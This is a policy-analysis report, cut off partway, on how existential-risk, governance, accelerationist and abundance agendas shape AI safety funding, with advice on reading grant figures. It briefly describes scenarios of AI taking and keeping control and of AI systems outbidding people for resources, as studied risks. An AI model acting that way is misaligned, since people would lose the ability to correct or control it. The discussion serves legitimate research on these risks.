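# How Competing Agendas for the AI Transition Shape Which Safety Work Gets Funded

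## The AI transition, problem frames and grant data

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence comes to do much of the work and decision-making that people do now. Funders already pay researchers and campaigners to prepare for it, but they disagree about which preparations matter most. In a September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building (the training, events and new organisations that bring people into a field). Ten other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a coalition that MacArthur introduced as a way to give people a stake in AI's future.

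Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving both want AI to go well. Spread evenly, Humanity AI's $500 million pledge comes to $100 million a year, a tenth of Coefficient Giving's figure. That ratio is a poor measure of how funding divides between different views of the main problem with AI. A commitment dated 2026 can include money for 2027 and 2028, and the $500 million covers grants that the ten foundations make from their own budgets as well as a shared fund. Funders also use the same words for different things, so their terms need to be defined before the amounts are compared.

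Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has long planned around "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) defined this as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment to show how much more the industrial revolution changed them than the Black Death or the world wars did. A foundation can plan for the AI transition without expecting a change that large.

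Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly. *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, which Watney wrote on taking charge of public policy at Coefficient Giving, uses "the alignment problem" for the question of whether people can build institutions wise and capable enough to steer through the transition. Almost any grant to a think tank would count as alignment under that definition, so the narrow sense is more useful for tracking funding. Distribution means who receives the income, jobs, ownership and power that AI creates or removes.

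Safety work is the hardest of these terms to define. It covers research, testing, policy and training meant to reduce harm from AI, but people disagree about which harms count. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race sits among AI papers, files misalignment, misuse and loss of control under "safety", and discrimination, privacy loss and unfair burdens under "ethics". It follows the dominant definition in AI developers' safety frameworks, and it calls such definitions a design choice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the two literatures and found words for catastrophic risk only in the safety papers, while AI's effects on working conditions came up far more in the ethics papers. Anyone who uses this division to total "AI safety funding" will therefore leave out most labour research.

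### Four agendas

In this report, an agenda is a programme for the AI transition that names a main problem, a remedy and who should act. Four agendas cover most of the debate.

Supporters of the existential-risk agenda think the first task is to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2023, hundreds of AI experts signed the agenda's best-known text, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" (reprinted in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people later signed a stronger demand for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

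Supporters of the governance agenda think the first task is to build laws, oversight and institutions. One branch starts from catastrophic risk. Watney, for example, asks for a well-funded federal AI testing centre, outside auditors and an accident investigator for AI. The other branch starts from public accountability. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, for example, refuses to leave decisions "to a handful of companies and leaders within them".

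The accelerationist agenda is the view that the main danger is slow or blocked AI progress. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", a claim that Fortune (2023) quoted and disputed.

The abundance agenda is the view that scarcity is the main problem, that barriers to building and inventing cause it, and that AI can help remove those barriers. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) blamed regulation and "institutional sclerosis" for high costs and slow progress, and proposed to fund reform of zoning, permitting and clinical trials.

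Berger and Reid left AI out of their case. Watney has since connected the two, arguing that if AI makes new drug candidates cheap to generate, slow and expensive clinical trials will hold back more of them.

The labels are tools for analysis, and many people and funders hold more than one of these views. Watney oversees both AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund at the grantmaker that leads on AI safety, and argues that the two jobs belong together because both depend on capable institutions. The Abundance Institute (2025), a nonprofit, told the US government that it strongly supported an executive order on American AI dominance, a position most accelerationists could endorse. Within the existential-risk camp, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues for moving well beyond traditional AI safety, to the concentration of power among humans and the welfare of AI systems.

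### What a problem frame does

A problem frame is a statement of what is wrong, what causes it and what would fix it. The idea comes from the study of news and protest movements. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. A writer's omissions can matter as much as what is included, because readers rarely supply a cause or remedy that the text never mentions.

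Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people when the researchers described it as saving 200 people, but by 22 percent when they described the same outcome as 400 people dying.

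Grantmakers have more time to decide than experimental subjects, and more than two options. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. A grant announcement that repeatedly mentions extinction is evidence of how the funder talks, but it doesn't establish whether fear of extinction motivated the grant.

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) bears more directly on funding. Benford and Snow reviewed research on how movements argue and separated diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame) from prognosis (what to do about it) and from the call to act. Some of the studies suggested that once activists have named a problem and its cause, fewer solutions look "reasonable" to them. Benford and Snow called this an open empirical question and cited a handful of case studies as evidence. They also found that groups can agree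 on a problem and still disagree about its cause. Peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war but were divided over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers.

Two people who both see a safety problem in a forecast that AI will eliminate millions of jobs within a few years may want to fund quite different things. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, told Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, that unemployment on a certain scale "could destabilize our country and our democracy". She has founded a nonprofit, RAISE US, with more than $500 million to spend on education and training. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to ban superintelligence, lists economic displacement among dangers that include human extinction, and proposes the ban as the remedy.

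Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats much the same forecast as largely a problem of taxes and transfers. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that Amodei suggests governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Others see no problem. Andreessen's manifesto, which Hagy (2023) described on its release in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, opens with "We are being lied to" and lists the belief that technology takes jobs among the lies.

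Funders who accept the same forecast might pay for retraining, a campaign against superintelligence, tax economists, or nothing.

### How to read a grant figure

Funders publish figures for commitments (money a funder has promised), recommendations (money evaluators have advised a donor to give), and disbursements (money a funder has paid). Adding the three together does not give a meaningful total.

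The amount a funder announces can be much larger than the amount it has paid out. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. These figures come from press reports collected in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a platform where people post grant proposals in public. Two accurate figures for the foundation's funding could therefore differ by a factor of four, depending on whether they count commitments or payments.

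Some announced funding has not even been committed. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but its stockholders still had to approve the plan. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found little information about which organisations or issues the fund would support. The value of those shares will also rise and fall with the company's value.

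Recommended amounts can also change after they are announced. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, announced $64.58 million in recommendations for its main 2026 round and cut the figure to $63.13 million within about two weeks. It also publicly withdrew one recommendation after an early part of the money had gone out. Grants made through advisers can also be counted twice. Longview Philanthropy moves most of its money by recommending grants for wealthy donors to make, so the same dollar can appear in both Longview's total and the donor's.

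A multi-year grant inflates a funder's total for the year it is announced, so it must be converted to an annual amount before being compared with another funder's yearly spending. Coefficient Giving reported a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, but the money covers three years, or about $23 million a year. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to AI safety over "three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year.

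Double counting comes mostly from regranting, in which one funder gives money to an organisation that gives it out again. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, so a list that includes both will count some money twice. Manifund warns of this in its own table but thinks it makes little difference to the overall picture. That seems right for dollars, since BlueDot had given out about $9 million by November 2026, compared with Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. But it is badly wrong for the number of grants. BlueDot made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them in 2026, while the public list for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund showed 75 for that year, so a chart of grant counts would make BlueDot look like the much larger funder.

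Regranting also makes the field's funding look more diverse than it is, because one donor can give through several funders. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and has put money into Lightcone Commons, a newer pooled scheme.

Manifund found three large grants missing from Coefficient Giving's database: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to the research lab Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Together they total at least $240 million, about as much as all 75 of the 2026 grants listed for the main AI fund. Some of this gap may be due to delay, since Coefficient Giving had announced all three grants elsewhere and often adds grants to the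 database late. It also re-dates or reclassifies grants; the 2025 total for one of its other funds, for example, fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks. Any figure from such a database therefore needs a retrieval date.

### Sorting grants by problem

A simple rule for sorting grants is to file each one under the problem named in the sentence where the funder states the grant's purpose, regardless of the funder's reputation or the programme's name. If the sentence gives two problems equal weight, the grant is mixed, and if it names none, the grant stays unassigned.

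Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution funds alignment research, so it goes under alignment. The same funder's call for proposals on global health, circulated in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), offers $10–30 million for work on AI's risks and benefits, with particular attention to people in poorer countries, so it goes under distribution. Sorting by funder would have put both in the same category. Sorting by programme name would cause other errors, because the OpenAI Foundation includes AI's economic impacts in its "AI resilience" agenda, alongside model safety and cybersecurity, even though it develops the economic work separately.

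The rule is circular because grants sorted by the problem that the funder names will match the funder's problem frame more or less automatically. The match therefore doesn't show whether the frame influenced the funding. *Whose Safety?* concedes the same flaw in its own method. It had defined most work on social bias as ethics, so it could hardly present the finding that race research falls under ethics as a discovery. Testing whether a frame influenced funding requires evidence from outside the grant description, such as what the funder supported before it adopted the frame.

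The rule does not work for general-support grants, which fund an organisation and let it decide what to do, so these grants belong in a separate column. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in general support over three years. BlueDot began by providing AI safety courses. By late 2026 it was making grants at scale in both AI and biosecurity, and all ten projects it was advertising to would-be founders were in biosecurity. A coder who classified the grant by BlueDot's mission in 2025 would have put the whole sum under AI safety training, with two years of the money still to spend.

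## How four agendas rank alignment, distribution and growth

A grant's stated purpose identifies the problem the funder wanted to solve, but not the problems the funder thought could wait. A supporter of the existential-risk agenda and a supporter of the abundance agenda may both want alignment research, cheap energy and a decent income for people whose jobs disappear, but rank them differently. Four questions help show the differences: what the main problem is; whether alignment has to come first or is one engineering task among others; whether distribution is urgent, can wait, or will be taken care of by economic growth; and what would change the ranking.

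### Irreversible losses first

Supporters of the existential-risk agenda base their ranking on whether people could try again after a failure. If AI puts ten million people out of work and the government handles it badly, those people suffer real harm, but voters can replace the government and the next one can try something else. If AI kills everyone, or takes control and keeps it, humanity cannot learn from the catastrophe and design better safeguards afterwards, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out.

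Irreversibility alone doesn't settle the ranking, because an irreversible event with a one-in-a-trillion chance could safely wait. The argument also needs a probability high enough to worry about and some reason to think that work done now would lower it. With those, it doesn't need assumptions about the distant future. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

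In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare across all time, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later offered a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines existential catastrophe as either extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a global tyranny that never ended would count.

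On this view, alignment is a precondition. A powerful AI system with the wrong aims could undo any existing tax or welfare policy, while a system that did what people intended could help them design better ones. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse described the "tempting plan" of aligning superintelligent AI and then relying on it to solve other problems. Anyone who accepts this plan can leave most questions of distribution until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the plan made sense in many cases, but added that some challenges would arrive too early for such AI to help. Müller and Spielkamp, who criticize the agenda, quote the passage in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* as an example of what worries them.

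A lower estimate of the risk would change the ranking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI weaken, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better causes to work on. A longer timescale would have a similar effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of how speakers reason about AI risk, records two who set the danger aside because they think it is distant, and that if it is centuries away, people nearer the time will be better placed to act. Five others consider threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change more credible than an AI catastrophe.

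Some people who share Bostrom's concern for the long-term future still reject his rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI, splits the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. An action that changes both is worth

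(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the world better if it avoids catastrophe. Under Maxipok, people should focus almost entirely on the first term.

In Forethought's example, terrorists could use bioweapons to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable from then on. The lower risk adds 1 percent to the future's expected value and the authoritarian control subtracts 5 percent, for a net loss of 4 percent. Forming the government would still be the right choice under Maxipok, because that principle puts reducing existential risk first.

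Bostrom answers that likely futures may fall into two clusters, one very good and one very bad, with little in between. In that case a 5 percent loss would rarely arise, and only the odds of reaching the good cluster would matter. Forethought finds this implausible because an immortal dictator could produce a society of almost any quality, depending on what he wanted, and later generations might divide resources among groups with quite different values. It concludes that people who care about the long term should also work on the values, institutions and distributions of power that this century may lock in. It suggests, among other things, ensuring that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern advanced AI. Forethought's argument therefore raises the distribution of power to the same rank as existential risk but does not change the rank of income distribution.

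### Economic displacement as a route to loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) accepts that a permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe. It argues that ordinary economic displacement could cause such a loss even if no AI system plots against people or malfunctions.

Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a less visible reason, which is that institutions need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour. Companies therefore have to sell things people want and pay people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictatorship needs police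 and soldiers who will follow orders.

AI could remove that need step by step. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to faster rivals. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes those workers easier to replace. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so households have less to spend and companies have less reason to cater to them. The state comes to rely on revenue from AI profits instead of citizens' work, and automated security forces don't refuse orders. The companies that gain from these changes have more money to influence politicians and public opinion.

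Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In "relative disempowerment", people are materially comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or a universal basic income, but have less and less say over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. GDP could rise throughout either process, so neither would be detectable from growth figures.

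If this is right, alignment can't come first with distribution waiting behind it. Every AI system could do exactly what its operators asked while the economy as a whole stopped responding to people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call methods for aligning individual systems "not sufficient". (They also apply the word "alignment" to economies and states, which makes their conclusion sound more paradoxical than it is.)

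The usual remedies for inequality don't rank first either. If citizens live on government transfers funded by AI profits, they depend on the government for their income, while it no longer depends on their taxes. A basic income would relieve their poverty but could still reduce their political leverage. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, meaning that the state has to correct a failing economy just as citizens lose influence over the state. They want researchers to start by measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

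The scenario's most doubtful assumption is that people will let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios each change makes the next one worse, and no opposition forms that could slow or reverse the trend. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, and thinks it may begin well before the most advanced systems exist, because people act on what they believe is coming.

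There is some early evidence for this. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* reports that some Virginia Democrats campaigned successfully against data centres, and that Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator in 2025 amid anger over energy prices. Several counties have paused data centre construction.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth against it, and they argue that a state with automated surveillance could stop unrest before it became a threat. Jedlička's objection is therefore more convincing for the early stages, when governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, than for the late ones. Opponents would have to win lasting protections during those early stages, which would take much more than a few pauses on building data centres.

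### Two kinds of governance

People in the catastrophic-risk branch of the governance agenda mostly share the existential-risk agenda's fears but disagree with it about what is holding safety back. They think a company might know how to make a system safer but skip the work because a rival is ahead. They still rank alignment near the top, but they want outsiders to be able to check it, which is why Watney is interested in auditors and a federal testing centre. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies in the summer of 2025 and gave none of them more than a D for existential safety planning. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns against superintelligence, but anyone who finds its grades roughly fair has a reason to want enforceable rules as well as more research.

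The public-accountability branch starts with who controls AI now. In the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) identify the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies as the main problem. They care less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society. They argue that these companies control the data, computing resources and talent that large-scale AI requires, and have therefore shaped the whole field around methods that only they can afford. Banks, employers and immigration authorities then use the resulting systems on people who often can't see them, refuse them or appeal their decisions.

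Brennan and her co-authors consider distribution urgent because they see it as part of the main problem. They argue that AI's productivity gains go to companies while workers get closer surveillance and less stable jobs. Alignment would not fix this, because software that helps an employer monitor staff and make their jobs less stable already does what its user wants.

Brennan and colleagues also cited research showing that AI systems often failed at basic tasks. A companion chapter, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI systems have become far more capable since then, so this evidence now carries much less weight. But the argument about power doesn't depend on it, because Brennan and her co-authors wrote that their case held "whether or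 not the technology even works well", and more capable AI gives its owners more power.

The same chapter calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people invoke it to override every other goal. It adds that warnings about existential risk have a similar effect. By portraying AI as all-powerful, it argues, they attract investment and feed the idea that the United States must keep the technology from China. The chapter may well be right about these effects, but they have no bearing on whether the warnings are correct. The argument also fits some warnings better than others, since investors would be unlikely to welcome a ban on superintelligence.

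Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticise the method behind the existential-risk ranking. They say that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today. They also object that the 1 percent is an opinion, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Finally, they argue that rights don't belong in such a calculation, because a benefit to someone else doesn't cancel the violation of a person's dignity.

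Counting only people alive today still gives 80 million expected deaths, which answers the first complaint, but it doesn't make the 1 percent estimate any more reliable. If the probability were a hundred times lower, expected deaths would fall to 800,000, and a funder who thinks it could be that low might reasonably put malaria first.

Müller and Spielkamp go too far when they say that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their method. Forethought used much the same method and concluded that institutions and the distribution of power also deserve priority. But it valued them for their effects on the distant future, so the method still offers little to someone whose loan an algorithm wrongly refused. Müller and Spielkamp also think longtermists neglect the danger that rights violations will erode democracy and leave society unable to coordinate,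 and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. Kulveit and colleagues, who start from the opposite camp, describe a similar path through weakening institutions.

Neither organisation dismisses technical safety. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously and wants assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights, with affected people taking part. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute summarised press comments in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established risk assessment standards. For Khlaaf, then, safety is an existing engineering discipline that AI companies could be using.

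The AI Now Institute's account suggests that corporate concentration would be a weaker candidate for the main problem if many independent developers could compete, or if the public gained real control over how institutions use AI. The institute notes that new companies seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023, but that the list of leading firms had hardly changed two years later.

### The cost of delay

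Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" makes its case for faster AI in a few lines. It argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down kills people it would have saved. Andreessen calls this a form of murder. He lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas that hold technology back.

Andreessen ranks growth first and argues that it takes care of distribution. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, leaving the rest to everyone else. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals in the care of the state.

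Whether delaying AI would save lives on balance depends on how much the delay reduces the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, which is far too generous an assumption, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75 percent of the people now alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented one death in ten, that threshold would fall to 0.075 points.

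That sum leaves out future generations. Bostrom included them in 2003 and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who doesn't accept that conclusion should still disagree with Andreessen if they think that AI carries an extinction risk of several percent and that a year of extra work would remove a fair part of it. If they think the risk is negligible, or that developers would waste the year, they should side with him.

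Andreessen's claim also assumes that the AI would have worked, since it counts the people a working system would save. A diagnostic system that misses tumours or a self-driving car that fails in fog causes deaths if it is released too early. Alignment work and testing are meant to make systems work as intended. An accelerationist can treat this as ordinary engineering that companies will do because customers demand it. That is plausible for cars, where failures are visible and manufacturers can fix them, but much less plausible for failures that nobody survives or that no customer notices.

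Andreessen's claim that delaying AI leads to deaths also treats "AI" as too broad a category. Frazier (2025), in *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish*, imagines a shortage of AI chips from 2028 to 2031. A university project for predicting severe storms shuts down for lack of computing power, and more people die in the hurricanes of 2030. Delay does lead to deaths in this scenario, but the big AI companies get through the shortage on their existing chips while startups and research institutions have to stop. The storm forecasters needed a share of the chips, and faster progress at the leading companies might not have helped them.

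Haste can also cause harm. The New Republic cites Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI began running a data centre without first going through the permitting process and added to the pollution in a community that already had dirty air.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has applied the same reasoning to climate change. According to AI Now Institute researchers, he dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that humans aren't organised to solve the problem and would do better to build AI that can. This closely resembles the plan MacAskill and Moorhouse found tempting, which also relies on a future AI system to solve other problems, but Schmidt's version leaves out aligning that system first.

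Andreessen's confidence about distribution also has a weak point. The benefits of past inventions reached ordinary people largely as cheaper goods, which they bought with their wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if AI replaces labour in general, households lose much of their purchasing power unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Andreessen doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, but a long fall in labour's share of income, with no rise in what ordinary households could afford, ought to count.

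### Supply before redistribution

Supporters of the abundance agenda also put growth first, because when a government helps people pay for something scarce and supply doesn't increase, prices go up. The political scientist Steven Teles describes six versions of the agenda in a 2025 essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He argues that unless costs fall, the surge in demand from free college and single-payer health care would trap the government in a cycle of rising subsidies and prices. By the same logic, much of a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would go to landlords in cities that block new housing.

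Teles writes in *Varieties of Abundance* that all six versions of abundance share two opponents: established interests that block newcomers, and a state too bound by procedure to do difficult things. The versions differ widely on distribution. Teles himself considers strong social insurance essential. Supporters of what he calls Red Plenty want huge public projects built with union labour, and might use AI to do the planning that prices do in a market. Liberal Abundance, where he places Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, combines looser housing rules with public goods and social insurance. Cascadian Abundance focuses on building clean energy and dense cities quickly. A moderate version combines supply-side reform with centrist Democratic politics.

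The two versions furthest to the right are close to accelerationism. Abundance Dynamists favour "permissionless innovation" and blame regulation for slow progress. They would spend more on science and less on traditional welfare, because they think redistribution competes with investment. But they are surprisingly open to a universal basic income as a way to win support for market reforms. Supporters of Dark Abundance want American pre-eminence in AI as an instrument of foreign policy, and see abundant energy as central to powering the technology. Teles calls the categories ideal types and says they are partly an exercise in imagining what the movement will become. Alignment isn't among the goals he sets out for any of the six.

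Others have included safety in an abundance programme. *Preparing for Launch* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, introduced a collection of proposed AI projects. It argued that markets would be slow to build some of the tools society most needs, so governments and philanthropists should pay for them directly. The proposals include using AI to rewrite vulnerable open-source software in a safer programming language, as well as work to speed up science. Under this approach, safety tools are built alongside other technology, without delaying it.

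Frazier also wants to build, starting with public computing resources and public data banks that would let universities, nonprofits and startups compete with the largest companies. He endorses an Institute for Progress proposal for special zones with faster permits for renewable energy to power data centres. He also objects to the patchwork of state AI laws, which he thinks burdens small developers more than large ones. His programme is distributive in that it would share out the means of building AI, but he says little about the income of people whom AI replaces.

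Critics on the left think the agenda serves the AI industry, whatever its supporters intend. Researchers at the AI Now Institute call it a "very convenient tool" for companies that want energy and public subsidies. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that data centres' power demand would grow 160 percent by 2030, and ask why people who want abundant clean energy aren't more troubled that AI companies are absorbing the supply. The New Republic adds that the movement's 2025 conference gave as much of its schedule to AI as to housing, and that technology trade associations helped sponsor it.

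Some in the movement reject the connection. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted that conference, recalled telling someone who asked about the movement's position on AI, "We want nothing to do with that." But Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organising group, lists AI as one of its five core policy areas. Teles is more conciliatory, arguing that supporters of abundance and critics of corporate power both blame a lack of competition for restricted supply and rising inequality, and disagree mainly about how much antitrust law can do.

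The New Republic concedes that nothing in abundance thinking requires enthusiasm for AI, which weakens its points about sponsors and conference schedules. Its point about procedure is harder to answer, because the movement wants to cut back the public hearings, environmental lawsuits and air-quality rules that neighbours use to stop data centres. A supporter could reply that apartment blocks and data centres fall under different rules, so reformers can loosen the first set and keep the second. That is reasonable, but it requires the movement to decide which projects deserve obstacles, and its members disagree. Teles expects a fight between those who want more innovation in AI and cryptocurrency and those who would rather restrain digital technology in favour of physical industry.

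Evidence that scarcity was no longer the main constraint would change the ranking. If AI made goods plentiful but many people couldn't afford them because they had no wages, building more would not solve the problem.

### Positions that fit none of the four

Some proposals combine priorities that the agendas treat separately. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It draws on Kulveit and colleagues' fear that governments will neglect citizens once AI companies supply most public revenue, and concludes that legislators must pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. Its case for acting urgently on distribution therefore rests on a concern from the literature on loss of control.

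The proposed tax on AI could itself make a government dependent on AI revenue. Both papers compare this danger to the dependence of some states on oil revenue. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens there are fairly well off but cannot vote their rulers out, so the comparison supports the fear of lost political power much better than the fear of poverty. Norway may show how to avoid the danger, since it was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A token tax might be safe if voters decided who controlled the money while the government still needed their work.

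Unions have found more practical common ground with AI policy groups. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, signed a statement with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI safety. The statement, published by the Economic Policy Institute, calls for federal AI law to set a minimum standard and allow stronger protections. The signatories can support this without agreeing on whether job losses or dangerous AI systems matter more, so the statement doesn't rank the two.

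Where supporters of a position haven't said what would change their minds, the last column of the table gives what their arguments imply.

| Position | Main problem | Alignment | Distribution | Growth | What would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk agenda | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Precondition for everything else | Mostly deferred | Welcome once AI is safe | A much lower or more distant risk |
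| Governance agenda, catastrophic-risk branch | AI developers without outside checks | High priority, and outsiders must verify it | Matters mainly as power over AI | Acceptable under oversight | Proof that developers manage the risk unaided |
| Governance agenda, public-accountability branch | Concentrated corporate power | One engineering task, which leaves power where it is | Urgent | Suspect, because companies keep the gains | Real competition or public control |
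| Accelerationist agenda | Slow or blocked progress | One engineering task | Solved by growth | First | Growth that leaves most households no better off |
| Abundance agenda | Scarcity caused by barriers | Absent from Teles's six versions; one project among many for the Institute for Progress | Ranges from strong social insurance to less welfare | First, through greater supply | Plentiful goods that people lack the income to buy |
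| *Fits none:* Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Necessary but not sufficient | Urgent, though state transfers can backfire | Can hide the loss of control | Opposition that wins lasting protections early |
| *Fits none:* Forethought | Existential risk and the lock-in of bad institutions | High priority, but not the only one | Urgent for power, silent on income | Not ranked | Evidence that futures are either near-perfect or worthless |
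| *Fits none:* *Position* | Governments with no incentive to serve citizens | Not the remedy | Urgent, through early taxation | A source of revenue | Evidence that AI revenue makes governments less accountable even with early safeguards |

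## How a frame enters a grant decision

A team of economists might want $2 million to track which jobs AI is replacing and to test ways of supporting the people who lose them. Their chances depend partly on how good the plan is, but also on which fund they apply to, how it words its call for proposals, whom it picks as evaluators, and how those evaluators compare one problem with another. At each of these points, the funder's view of the main problem can help the application or make it fail, sometimes before anyone has read it.

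### The fund and the call

Large funders divide their money before applications arrive. At Coefficient Giving, the economists would fit the $10–30 million call on global health and AI. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists possible single grants from under $100,000 to $10 million and a closing date of 21 August 2026. The economists would need between 7 and 20 percent of the total, and would compete with other health and economic projects, not with alignment research. A programme officer who thought their study was worth more than a typical alignment grant would have to persuade colleagues to move money between funds.

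Some funders don't take unsolicited applications for AI safety work. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for such work. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts no unsolicited requests. At funders like these, the staff's idea of the problem determines where they look for grantees.

Suppose the economists miss the August deadline and turn to Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving opened on 9 September 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations. It offers from $200,000 for a new venture to more than $200 million for one ready to expand. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page makes its case by comparing AI with industries that already have safety institutions. Aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. The economists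 might well see deposit insurance as a precedent for insuring people against losing wages to AI. But Coefficient Giving automatically filters out any submission "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI".

The filter applies to a submission's subject, so a study of wages would fail regardless of its quality. Coefficient Giving says it uses the filter to manage the number of submissions. This is reasonable, since every call needs limits and this one is for catastrophic risk. But it means nobody compares the economists' plan with the projects that pass the filter.

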